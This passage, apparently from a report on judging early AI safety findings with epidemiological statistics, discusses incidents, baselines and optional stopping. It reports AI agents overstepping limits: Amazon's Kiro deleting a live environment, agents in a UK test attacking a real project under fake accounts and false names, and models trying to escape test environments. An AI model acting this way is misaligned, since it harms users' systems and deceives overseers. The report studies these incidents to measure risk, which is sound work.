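# Reporting unexpected early safety findings from newly deployed AI systems

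## What an early safety finding is, and what it leaves unsettled

When a developer releases a new AI system, or a company starts using one internally, reports of odd or harmful behaviour tend to arrive before anyone knows how often to expect it. An early safety finding is an observation from this period that suggests the system is less safe than people believed, or unsafe in a way they had not considered. It can be a statistic, such as a rise in complaints after an update, or a single transcript in which an agent (an AI system that can act on a computer, for instance by running commands) wipes a customer's data.

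Such findings still arise when systems are tested before release. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues that the most serious risks of advanced systems often emerge only in real use, and that developers keep finding unexpected behaviour in models they have already released. Drug regulators and epidemiologists have faced the same problem for much longer, and most of the vocabulary below comes from them.

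### One outage and the words for it

In mid-December 2025 a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down. The Financial Times reported the event two months later, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises its account. Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro's solution was to delete the environment and rebuild it. In a public rebuttal, Amazon accepts that there was a disruption but says it affected only one service in one of AWS's 39 regions (Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending). The company blames a misconfigured role that gave the engineer wider permissions than intended.

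An *incident* is a single event in which an AI system caused harm or went beyond its permissions. Here, a system causes harm if its action contributed to the harm, even if the system was not at fault. The December outage qualifies if Kiro carried out the deletion. The newspaper's sources say it did, and Amazon does not deny this in its rebuttal.

Other definitions of an incident differ from the one used here. *Name it to tame it* sets out the OECD's proposed definition, which requires actual harm and calls potential harm a "hazard". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses, and they found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Legal definitions of a serious incident differ again. Suppose an agent deletes a live database without permission and an engineer restores it before any customer notices. Wei and Heim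 would record an incident, while the OECD's wording suggests a hazard. The definition used here counts it as an incident because the agent exceeded its permissions.

Anyone counting incidents needs a *case definition*, the written rule that decides which events count. *Lesson 6*, an outbreak training text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warns against the common mistake of including the factor under investigation in the rule. If investigators suspect that people in a building's west wing are falling ill more often, they should not define a case as illness among people who worked there. In the Amazon dispute, the count for December is zero if the rule is "outages due to AI error" and at least one if it is "outages in which an AI tool made the change". Only the second rule leaves the question of blame open to investigation.

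*Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, measured in units such as sessions, runs or miles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". For Kiro, a sensible unit would be a session in which the tool had permission to change a live system. Neither side of the dispute has said how many such sessions there were, and without that number the outage can't be expressed as a rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fleet of self-driving cars that drives more miles has more chances to crash, so its crash count depends on both how the system behaves and how much it is used.

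The *baseline rate* is the number of incidents per unit of exposure expected if nothing has changed. It is often higher than people assume. In *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013) estimated how many people would fall ill by coincidence after a mass vaccination by applying the ordinary incidence of each disease to the weeks after the dose. Among 10 million vaccinated people, they expected 7.71 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, within six weeks, even if the vaccine caused none. If a newspaper found seven such cases, its reports could all be accurate without being evidence against the vaccine.

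A *signal* is an unconfirmed finding that is strong enough to deserve follow-up. The term comes from drug safety, where the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) applies it to information that makes a new causal link, or a change in a known one, likely enough "to justify verificatory action". This threshold is deliberately fairly low, because the finding only has to be worth checking. A single case of an agent deleting a live environment plausibly meets it.

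A *confirmed finding* is a signal that has held up in data which nobody used to discover it, under a test that the investigators fixed beforehand. Nothing in the published exchange over Kiro comes near this. (The word is stronger here than in European drug regulation, where a signal passes through "confirmation" first and full assessment only later.)

### Three questions that come apart

Every early finding raises the questions of whether the event happened as described, whether it happens more often than expected, and why the system did it.

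In the Kiro case, the parties agree most about what happened. Both accept that there was a disruption in December, but they disagree about how serious it was and about a second event, described by the newspaper's sources, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that this second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The disagreement was therefore about where the event happened and how much it mattered, which is much narrower than it first seemed from Amazon's rebuttal.

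There is almost no evidence of how often AI tools contribute to outages. A senior AWS employee spoke of at least two outages. The Decoder reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. Both statements could be true. Testing whether it was a coincidence would require knowing what share of changes to live systems agents make and what share of outages follow from those changes. If agents made 30% of the changes and carried the same risk as engineers working by hand, about 30% of the outages would involve an agent by chance alone, whereas 60% would need an explanation. Amazon's statement includes neither figure, so it is unclear whether anyone compared the rates and found them equal or never compared them.

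The most heated argument was about the cause. Amazon attributes the deletion to the permissions. The newspaper adds that AWS engineers treated the tools as extensions of themselves, with the same permissions, and that in both cases no second person had to approve the change. These explanations are compatible. The permissions explain why the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did so when it could have repaired it.

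Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Even if Amazon is right about the cause in every detail, we still don't know how many other roles have the same flaw, or whether an agent with excessive permissions does damage more often than an engineer with the same permissions would. Amazon's remark that the same issue could occur with any developer tool does not settle the dispute over how often it occurs. Confirming that an event happened also does not show that such events have become more common. CDC uses *cluster* for a group of cases that looks unusual and *outbreak* when the cases exceed the expected number. Four adults with cancer in one neighbourhood form a cluster, but whether they exceed the expected number depends on how many people live there and on their risk factors.

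A real rise in incidents does not establish its cause, since it can come from a change in the model, harder tasks, looser permissions, or only more diligent reporting. A rate at or below the baseline does not show that the system is safe, because an agent can make fewer mistakes than its predecessor but in a new and more dangerous way. CDC therefore gives investigators separate steps for verifying the diagnosis, comparing observed with expected numbers, and testing explanations, though it notes that the order varies in practice.

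Amazon faced the same argument again in March 2026, this time mostly over frequency. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's retail website had four severe incidents in one week. According to the Financial Times, the first draft of an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and someone removed the reference before the meeting that was to discuss it. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that the outages were unrelated. In the incident that did involve AI tools, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, yet Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI". A reader cannot choose between "a pattern" and "one incident" without knowing how each side counted incidents,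 over which months, and out of how many changes. The deleted line is a reason to ask for those figures, but it does not provide them.

### Why a new deployment is hard to judge

"Deployment" here includes internal use, which can also have real consequences. Kiro was acting for Amazon's own engineers when the outage occurred. Testing is different because evaluators choose the task, the safeguards and the number of runs, and may be trying to provoke a failure. Cases from testing are labeled as such below.

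The most basic difficulty is that exposure starts small. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions, there is about a one in ten chance of seeing it in the first 10,000. If it does appear, the observed rate will be at least one in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high. Early data therefore tend either to miss rare failures or to overstate their rate. For severe crashes of self-driving cars, Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles. The wait is shorter when people take up a product quickly. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, a study of vaccine monitoring, found that the data became sensitive enough within one to two months for vaccines with quick uptake, such as seasonal influenza, but as late as month nine for those with slower uptake.

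The people and tasks an AI system encounters after deployment also differ from those in testing. A coding agent that evaluators tried on tidy sample projects will encounter old code, missing backups and users who approve every request without reading it. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a talk at a workshop of the US standards institute NIST, Turri (2026) describes AI failures as closely tied to the setting, the data and the components around the model. Wei and Heim add that new capabilities may be discovered after release and lead to types of incident that nobody had planned to count. A low failure rate in testing is evidence about how the system performs under test conditions, and it is uncertain how far that evidence applies to deployment.

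The system also changes while people are observing it. Turri lists data updates, retraining and even the response to an incident among the points at which things can go wrong. Each such change also makes earlier and later records harder to compare. After the December outage, Amazon reasonably introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so anyone who pools sessions from before and after that change assumes that the review made no difference.

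Finally, there is often no settled baseline. *Demonstration of background rates of three conditions of interest*, a study of vaccine surveillance in Ontario, notes that background rates are especially useful when a new vaccine arrives, but they tend to be missing when a new AI system does. Companies hold most of the data on use, as Stanford HAI points out, and Mengesha and colleagues find no agreement on how to analyse AI incidents or compare them over time. Outsiders have to use proxies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) measures exposure for self-driving cars by the autonomous miles in California's records, which is fairly direct. For deepfakes it uses the stars that users give to open-source projects on GitHub, which is far from a count of deepfakes. Public lists of incidents do not fill the gap either, because their counts depend on who publishes and not on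 how many times agents ran, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) acknowledges of its own catalogue.

### Two ways to be wrong

Someone still has to decide whether the finding indicates a real problem, and can make two kinds of error. They can declare a problem when there is none, which is a *false alarm*, or miss a real one, which is a *missed hazard*. Statisticians call these type 1 and type 2 errors, respectively. The *false alarm rate* of a procedure is the probability that it produces a false alarm when there is no problem.

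A false alarm can take a useful tool away from people who relied on it, send them back to an older version with worse faults, use up engineers' time, and make the next warning easier to ignore. A missed hazard lets the harm continue, usually while use is growing, and some harms, such as the deletion of a database with no backup, cannot be undone. If agents are no riskier than engineers, part of the delay added by Amazon's peer review achieves little; if they are riskier, each week before the review began carried avoidable risk. Which error is worse depends on the harm and on what people would use instead of the system, and no general ranking seems defensible.

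The vaccine study gives an idea of how large the trade-off between false alarms and missed effects can be. Comparing observed cases with historical background rates missed at most 20% of real effects, but it also flagged between 20% and 100% of the "negative controls", which are conditions the researchers chose because the vaccine should not cause them. Recalibrating the method against those controls reduced false alarms to the intended level but increased misses. Adjusting for age and sex, and measuring the background rate around a visit to a doctor, reduced false alarms with little effect on misses. A better comparison can therefore reduce one kind of error without adding much of the other, whereas a stricter threshold on the same data reduces false alarms only by missing more real effects.

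### A coding agent with six deletions

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A software company offers a coding agent that edits files and runs commands for its users. The agent occasionally deletes something without the user's permission. The previous version made 2 unauthorised deletions per 10,000 sessions. A newly released version makes 6 in its first 10,000.

The six deletions are incidents, the 10,000 sessions are the exposure, and 2 per 10,000 is a possible baseline rate. Together they make an early safety finding, which most people would probably call a signal. It is not yet confirmed, because the only data available are those that raised the suspicion.

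Someone should first read the six records to check whether the agent deleted something in each one without the user's permission. They should also check whether the records describe six separate events or one user running the same faulty script six times.

Whether six deletions is more than expected depends on more than the two rates. The old rate might be based on 20,000 sessions or two million. The company may have recorded deletions less carefully then, or defined them differently. The first users of the new version may also have the most ambitious projects. It also matters why the count was made at 10,000 sessions. The company may have planned to stop there, or the sixth deletion may have alarmed someone and prompted the count.

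The cause could be that the new model deletes more readily. But the company might also have changed the agent's instructions or default permissions in the same release, or users might have started trusting it with jobs that routinely involve deletion. While the new version keeps running, the company has to decide whether to leave it in place, restrict what it can delete, or bring back the old version, which also deleted things.

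## Counting incidents in a new deployment

The company with the coding agent has recorded six deletions. Before a deletion is counted, someone has to notice it, judge the report credible, merge it with other reports of the same event and check it against the case definition. A change in any of these steps can change the total even if the agent's behavior stays the same.

### How an event comes to light

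Users may never notice the deletion of a file they had forgotten, and some who do notice a deletion will restore the file from a backup and tell nobody. A count of complaints therefore covers only a fraction of the deletions, and that fraction can change. Suppose users reported only a third of the old version's deletions, so that the 2 recorded per 10,000 sessions reflected 6 actual deletions. If the new version deleted files at the same rate but came with an automatic check that catches every deletion, the company would record 6 per 10,000. No statistical test on the two counts would show that the increase came from better detection. The company could find out by running the new check on the old version's logs, if it kept them.

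Publicity also changes how much people report. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes a database of air accidents, reviews some of the research on this in aviation, where the record is longer than in AI. In US commercial aviation, voluntary reports tend to rise after accidents. News attention per fatal accident grew between 1996 and 2017, even though such accidents became rarer. But pilots in Greece told interviewers that worries about blame and their careers suppress incident reports. An engineer who approved an agent's command without reading it has similar reasons not to report what happened, so internal reports probably miss some of the cases in which staff share the blame.

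Companies also search more thoroughly for incidents after a first case. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three more cases, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*, relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI widened its investigation after finding evidence of other breakouts. In early August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported further cases from two outside testers. All of these cases came from testing. Within weeks, news coverage had gone from one case to many. More capable agents may explain some of that increase, but reviews of old logs also uncover past events,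 which look new on a timeline ordered by discovery date. Dating each event by when it occurred removes part of this distortion.

A careful company can look worse than a careless one because it detects more incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, lists investment in detection as a source of bias in the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose.

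### Why most automatic flags are false

A large deployment produces more sessions than people can read, so companies use classifiers, models that flag sessions that look like incidents. If incidents are rare, most of the flagged sessions can be false positives even when the classifier has a low false positive rate.

A classifier might flag 90% of the sessions with an unauthorised deletion and 1% of the others. If 6 of 10,000 sessions of the new version contain such a deletion, the classifier flags 5.4 of them on average, along with about 100 of the other 9,994. About 5% of those roughly 105 flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%.

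The raw number of flags is also nearly useless for comparing versions, so someone has to read the flagged sessions. At 2 deletions per 10,000 sessions, the same classifier would produce about 102 flags instead of 105, and chance typically moves the total by about 10 in either direction. If the new version's users wrote slightly odder scripts and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.2%, the company would get 20 extra flags with no extra deletions.

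Deletions that the classifier misses are harder to count. A random sample of a few hundred unflagged sessions would almost certainly contain none. A more practical method is to plant known deletions in test logs and see how many the classifier catches, though planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

### From reports to distinct incidents

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) give unusually full figures for what happens after detection. They searched the social network X for posts showing AI systems "scheming", which they define as covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of the developer or user, or behaving in related ways. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they collected 3,391,950 posts with an image or a link to a chat. An inexpensive language model, told to keep borderline posts, passed 183,420 of them. A stronger model then scored these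 on a written nine-point scale. To score 5, a post had to contain clear evidence, and scheming had to be a more plausible explanation than a mundane one. 895 posts scored 5 or higher, about one in 200 of those that passed the first screen. Merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

The total of 698 incidents depends heavily on the researchers' cut-off score of 5. Of those incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182. Neither cut-off is obviously wrong, but comparisons over time or between sources require the same one throughout.

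Removing duplicates also requires judgement. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged posts with similar wording. They also merged posts about the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if the texts were similar enough. They acknowledge that this can merge separate incidents or miss duplicates. All six deletions by the coding agent would involve the same product and kind of action, so a rule like this could count several of them as one. The company can avoid the problem by matching reports to session identifiers, which outsiders don't have.

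The study's most quotable result is that monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screen rose by a factor of only 1.7. The researchers use the second figure as a benchmark, and it makes it harder to attribute the whole rise to more people talking about scheming. But the number of posts doesn't measure how much people used agents, and use may have grown faster than discussion. Users may also have learned from a few viral screenshots what to capture and post, which would raise the share of posts with good evidence. The trend is a signal, but it doesn't show whether agents misbehaved more often per session.

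### Public incident databases

Most outsiders work from public catalogues such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, both of which draw on news reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that such databases miss whatever the media don't cover and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. In its data, OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. That count is weak evidence that OpenAI's products are riskier, because so many people use them and so many journalists write about them. Such databases also hardly capture slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that these harms rarely produce a single event that anyone could report.

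Public attention can raise or lower incident counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts more reports when AI is in the news and fewer once AI failures become routine, and suggests that under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect.

California is one of the few places where anyone can check a media-based count of incidents, because companies testing self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never recorded more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated, so the database was almost no help in identifying when collisions increased. The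 average reporting delay for self-driving incidents in the database was 170 days, so counts for the most recent months, which are the only months available for a newly released system, are likely to be too low.

An entry in such a database can also describe a single case, many cases or a general pattern, and some entries are duplicates. In the OECD's monitor, the scheming study's nearly 700 cases appear as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues searched the same monitor for US chatbots that had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025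 instances of harm, nearly all from two entries that summarised a whole class of conversations.

Even a clean count of incidents needs to be compared with the amount of use. From company figures and surveys, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that such harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which US users sought support on these subjects rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third. The estimate applies OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, which is a large assumption, and their own model gives only 59% weight to the conclusion that use grew while harm per conversation fell. I would not rely on the exact shares, but a raw count would not have shown that harm per conversation may have fallen.

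The coding-agent company can do better with its own logs if it chooses the right denominator. Suppose users of the old version let it delete files in 2,000 of every 10,000 sessions, while users of the new version do so in 4,000. The rate per 10,000 sessions in which deletion was possible is then 10 deletions for the old version and 15 for the new one, an increase of 1.5 times rather than threefold. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) says the most direct way to get such denominators is to partner with the organisations that run AI systems and use their audit data. It also recommends logging near misses, meaning failures that someone caught before the system carried them out.

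### Ten runs out of 122

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers the test, in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. On 28 July, general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and they then reviewed all 122 runs. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and is now auditing past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

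Incidents are better counted by run, because AISI repeated whole runs and each one either contained unsanctioned behaviour or did not. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives about 16%, but this is not the share of runs that contained such behaviour. The number of actions in a bad run depends on how long the agent persists and on how finely someone divides up what it did. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces the technical report's diagram of the worst case, in which the agent opened the malicious proposal, endorsed it from a second fake account, emailed both maintainers under false names and left a fake message for other AI agents. These actions all follow from one decision to attack the project, so counting them separately would treat the follow-up as fresh evidence of how often agents start such attacks.

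Incidents occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval of about 4.0% to 14.6%. That interval assumes the runs were independent, but one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the real uncertainty is probably wider. The overall rate also depends on the mix of models tested. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had incidents in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, with an interval of about 10% to 36%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 1 in 35 runs, and the other five models had none in 44.

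None of these rates transfers to the products people use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, and had given the agents open internet access. The task was to hack something, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under such conditions. The faulty prompt isn't the whole explanation, though, because in some runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside the rules. To estimate a rate for ordinary use from the 8.2%, we would need to know how often users set tasks like this, how often the classifiers would have stepped in, and how agents behave when the task can be solved within the rules. Nobody has published those numbers, and AISI says it cannot yet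 tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The test does show that the behaviour is possible, which is a good reason to look for it in deployment.

### "Tens of thousands" of incidents

Seven weeks later, Mills (2026) reported a far larger number in *Scoop*, an Axios report of 26 September. Unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The headline calls them security incidents, but the text describes them more broadly as cases in which models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". They include internal tests and real use, failed and successful attempts, and some tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

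Mills also notes that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small percentage can produce a total this large. If 5% of 400,000 runs contained something problematic, the total would be 20,000. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of certain runs, but the task in those runs could not be solved any other way. A total that combines such events with cases in which an agent did damage unprompted mostly measures how much testing the companies do. The problem may be "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knows, as the article claims, but the number can't support that claim without a breakdown.

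The story then lost details as other outlets repeated it. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) describes the behaviour as something the companies facilitate for internal safety testing, which leaves out the real-world cases. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) includes both testing and real-world cases, and also quotes Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on "dozens" of cases in which agents accessed information without authorisation. OpenAI had disclosed six instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Six, dozens and tens of thousands could all be correct, since each count uses a different case definition. The most useful figure to request would be the number of unprompted events in real use, together with the number of sessions.

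### Whether six deletions are too many

If the coding-agent company has done all this properly, it has six separate, verified deletions in 10,000 sessions, comparable exposure, and a baseline of 2. The Poisson distribution is the standard tool for calculating how often chance would produce such a count, and it applies when events occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. The table gives the probabilities for an unchanged rate and a doubled rate.

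| Deletions in 10,000 sessions | If the true rate is 2 | If the true rate is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 1 or 2 | 54.1% | 22.0% |
| 3 to 5 | 30.7% | 54.7% |
| 6 or 7 | 1.5% | 16.4% |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 5.1% |

If the deletion rate has not changed, the probability of six or more deletions is about 0.017. This is not the probability that the rate is unchanged. The calculation also assumes that the company chose 10,000 sessions in advance and did not stop when the count looked high.

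With only six events, the exact 95% interval for the new rate is wide, from about 2.2 to 13.1 per 10,000 sessions. The new version's rate could be barely higher than the old one's or more than six times as high.

The calculation so far treats the baseline of 2 as known, but the company estimated it from a count too. If that count was 20 deletions in 100,000 sessions, the two versions had 26 deletions between them, and the new version ran one eleventh of the sessions. If both versions have the same deletion rate, the probability that six or more of the 26 deletions came from the new version is about 0.026. If the baseline came from 4 deletions in 20,000 sessions, which is the same rate, the probability rises to about 0.077. With 400 deletions in two million sessions, it is about 0.017, the same as for a known baseline.

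Whether the incidents are independent matters more than any of this. If three of the six deletions came from one user running the same faulty script, there were only four independent events. The probability of four or more when 2 are expected is 0.14, which few people would find alarming. The same problem arises with actions and runs in AISI's test.

A count of zero also leaves a wide range of possible rates. By the *rule of three*, if no incident occurs in n sessions, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. This is because when 3 events are expected, the probability of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5%. If the new version had made no deletions in its 10,000 sessions, its true rate could still be as high as 3 per 10,000, which is worse than the old version's. The company would need about 15,000 sessions without a deletion to rule out a rate above 2 per 10,000. Similarly, the five models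 that took no unsanctioned actions in 44 of AISI's runs could, as a group, still take them in up to about 7% of runs.

### Forty kinds of failure

A company usually tracks other kinds of failure besides deletions, which may include leaked passwords, false claims that a test has passed, and unwanted purchases. Suppose it tracks 40 kinds, each independent of the others and with an expected count of 2. Each has a 98.3% chance of staying below six. Multiplying the 40 probabilities gives about a 51% chance that all of them stay below six, so the chance that at least one reaches six is about 49%. A company that reports only its worst category will therefore find a count at least as high as the six deletions about half the time, even if the new version is no different from the old one.

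The figure is lower if the categories overlap, because one bad session can raise several counts at once. It can also be much higher, because splitting forty categories by operating system and type of customer produces hundreds of comparisons, and nobody may have kept a list of them. The figure depends on how many counts could have raised the alarm, including those that didn't. An outsider who hears only about the deletions cannot know that number and should ask for it.

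The company could require a higher count before it reacts. If nothing has changed, the probability of eight or more incidents in any one category is 0.0011, so the chance of a false alarm across all 40 falls to about 4%. But if the deletion rate has doubled to 4, the table shows only a 5% chance of reaching eight, compared with 21% for six. It is better to name a few serious failures before release, apply the ordinary threshold to those, and treat an excess in any other category as a reason to look further. The 0.017 probability of six or more deletions needs little correction if deletions were on that list, but it can't be used as it is if someone noticed them only because their count was the highest of the 40.

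### Why the first number tends to be too high

Investigating only high counts exaggerates the size of an increase even when the increase is real. Suppose the true rate doubles from 2 to 4 deletions per 10,000 sessions in the new version, and the company investigates only if it sees six or more deletions in 10,000 sessions. About four times in five, it will see fewer. When it does investigate, the average count will be 4 × P(5 or more) / P(6 or more), which is 4 × 0.371 / 0.215, or about 6.9. From that count, the company would conclude that the rate had more than tripled.

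When the rate is unchanged at 2, the rare samples that reach six average about 6.4. The counts that get someone's attention are therefore similar whether the rate has doubled or stayed the same, so the excess over the baseline is a poor guide to how bad the problem is. The exaggeration is worst when exposure is small and the threshold is high, as is usual just after a release. It shrinks as sessions accumulate, because the observed rate tends to get closer to the true rate.

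If the true rate is 4 deletions per 10,000 sessions, the next 10,000 sessions will contain 4 on average. If the company has meanwhile told the agent to ask before it deletes anything, the count will probably fall, and the company may credit the new instruction with a drop that would have happened anyway.

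## Stopping or adding checks because a result looks striking

The 0.017 probability of six or more deletions holds only if the company decided in advance to count over 10,000 sessions. An engineer may instead have watched the log from the first day and raised the alarm once deletions seemed too frequent for the amount of use. Deciding when to stop collecting data based on the results so far is called *optional stopping*. It makes false alarms more common even if every deletion is real and nobody means to mislead.

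People can also distort a finding after the data have been collected. One way is *uneven checking*, which means searching harder for errors in some results than in others because of what the results show. A team that double-checks every alarming transcript but files the reassuring ones unread can end up with an accurate list of alarms and still misjudge the system.

### Why repeated looks raise the false alarm rate

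Imagine 1,000 new releases that are no worse than the versions they replace. After a first batch of sessions, the developers test each release at the 5% level, which produces false alarms for 5% of them, or 50 releases. They stop collecting data on those 50. For the other 950, they collect a second batch of the same size and test all the data again. This produces about 33 more false alarms, bringing the total to about 83. The total can only rise with further testing, because the developers retest only the releases that have passed. After five rounds, it is about 142.

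If the developers had waited and tested only once, after the fifth batch, about 50 releases would have set off a false alarm. So roughly 90 of the 142 false alarms come from early bad luck that later sessions would have diluted, which developers who stop at the alarm never see.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the classic calculations in 1969, showing that the false alarm rate becomes noticeably high well before the number of tests is very large. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives their results as 14.2% after five equally spaced looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. After ten looks the rate is about 19%, which fits the "nearly 20%" that the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports from McPherson's later work. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*,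 simulated studies with 100 looks and got 37.6%. The first few looks add the most, but the rate keeps climbing, and with no limit on looks a false alarm is eventually certain.

The chance of at least one false alarm would rise faster if each look used only new data. With five independent tests at the 5% level, it would reach 22.6%. *Sequential Analysis* explains that the second look includes the data from the first, so the tests tend to give the same result and the chance rises more slowly.

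Software companies face the same problem when they run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* describes a testing tool that automatically ended experiments at the first significant result, and calls this "a statistical abomination". It calculates that someone who peeks ten times using a 1% threshold has an actual false-positive rate of 5%. McPherson gives nearly the same figure, a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks for an overall rate of 5%. Planning stricter thresholds like these beforehand is one way to look repeatedly without inflating the false-positive rate, and the next section covers them.

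These figures assume measurements that can take any value and a test that detects changes in either direction. Deletions are counted in whole numbers, and the coding-agent company is looking only for increases, so its error rates are lower. The table shows what happens if the true rate is still 2 per 10,000 sessions and the company tests the running total after every 10,000 sessions, raising the alarm at the lowest count that is significant at 5%.

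| Sessions so far | Expected deletions | Count that raises the alarm | Chance of a false alarm if this is the only test | Chance of a false alarm by this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 20,000 | 4 | 9 | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| 30,000 | 6 | 11 | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| 40,000 | 8 | 14 | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| 50,000 | 10 | 16 | 4.9% | 8.4% |

Checking the log five times raises the false alarm rate from 4.9% to 8.4%, which many companies could probably accept. The rate rises much more if an engineer watches the log continuously. One deletion within the first 256 sessions is significant at the 5% level, as are two within the first 1,777 or three within the first 4,088. An engineer who raises the alarm as soon as the count is significant has about a 14.5% chance of a false alarm within the first 10,000 sessions, compared with 1.7% for a single test at the end.

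If a dashboard runs the test at every round number, 0.017 applies only to the test at 10,000 sessions, and the company has to allow for the other tests. If someone ran the test because the sixth deletion had just come in and six looked like a lot, the right figure depends on which other counts would have prompted a test, and the engineer may not know that. It helps to ask what the company would have done with three deletions at that point. If it would have kept counting, its decision to stop depended on the result.

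### Ending the watch when the numbers look good

Optional stopping can also hide a real problem. Suppose the new version's deletion rate has doubled to 4 per 10,000 sessions. The company plans to monitor deletions for 50,000 sessions and check the total after every 10,000, but its engineers are busy and close the review the first time the running total is no higher than expected at the old rate. They have about a 27% chance of closing it with a reassuring result. Nearly all of that comes from the first check, when there is a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer deletions. If they waited for all 50,000 sessions, the chance of a reassuring result would be about 1%.

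Ending a review early because the results look reassuring is a harder error to spot than a premature alarm. An alarm usually leads to more work on the system, which may expose the mistake. After a reassuring result, people move on, and nobody collects the data that would have contradicted it. Closing a quiet review also seems sensible because engineers have other work to do. Setting an end date in advance removes most of the problem, as does setting a minimum amount of exposure the system must reach before the review can close, however reassuring the results.

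### Medical trials that stopped early

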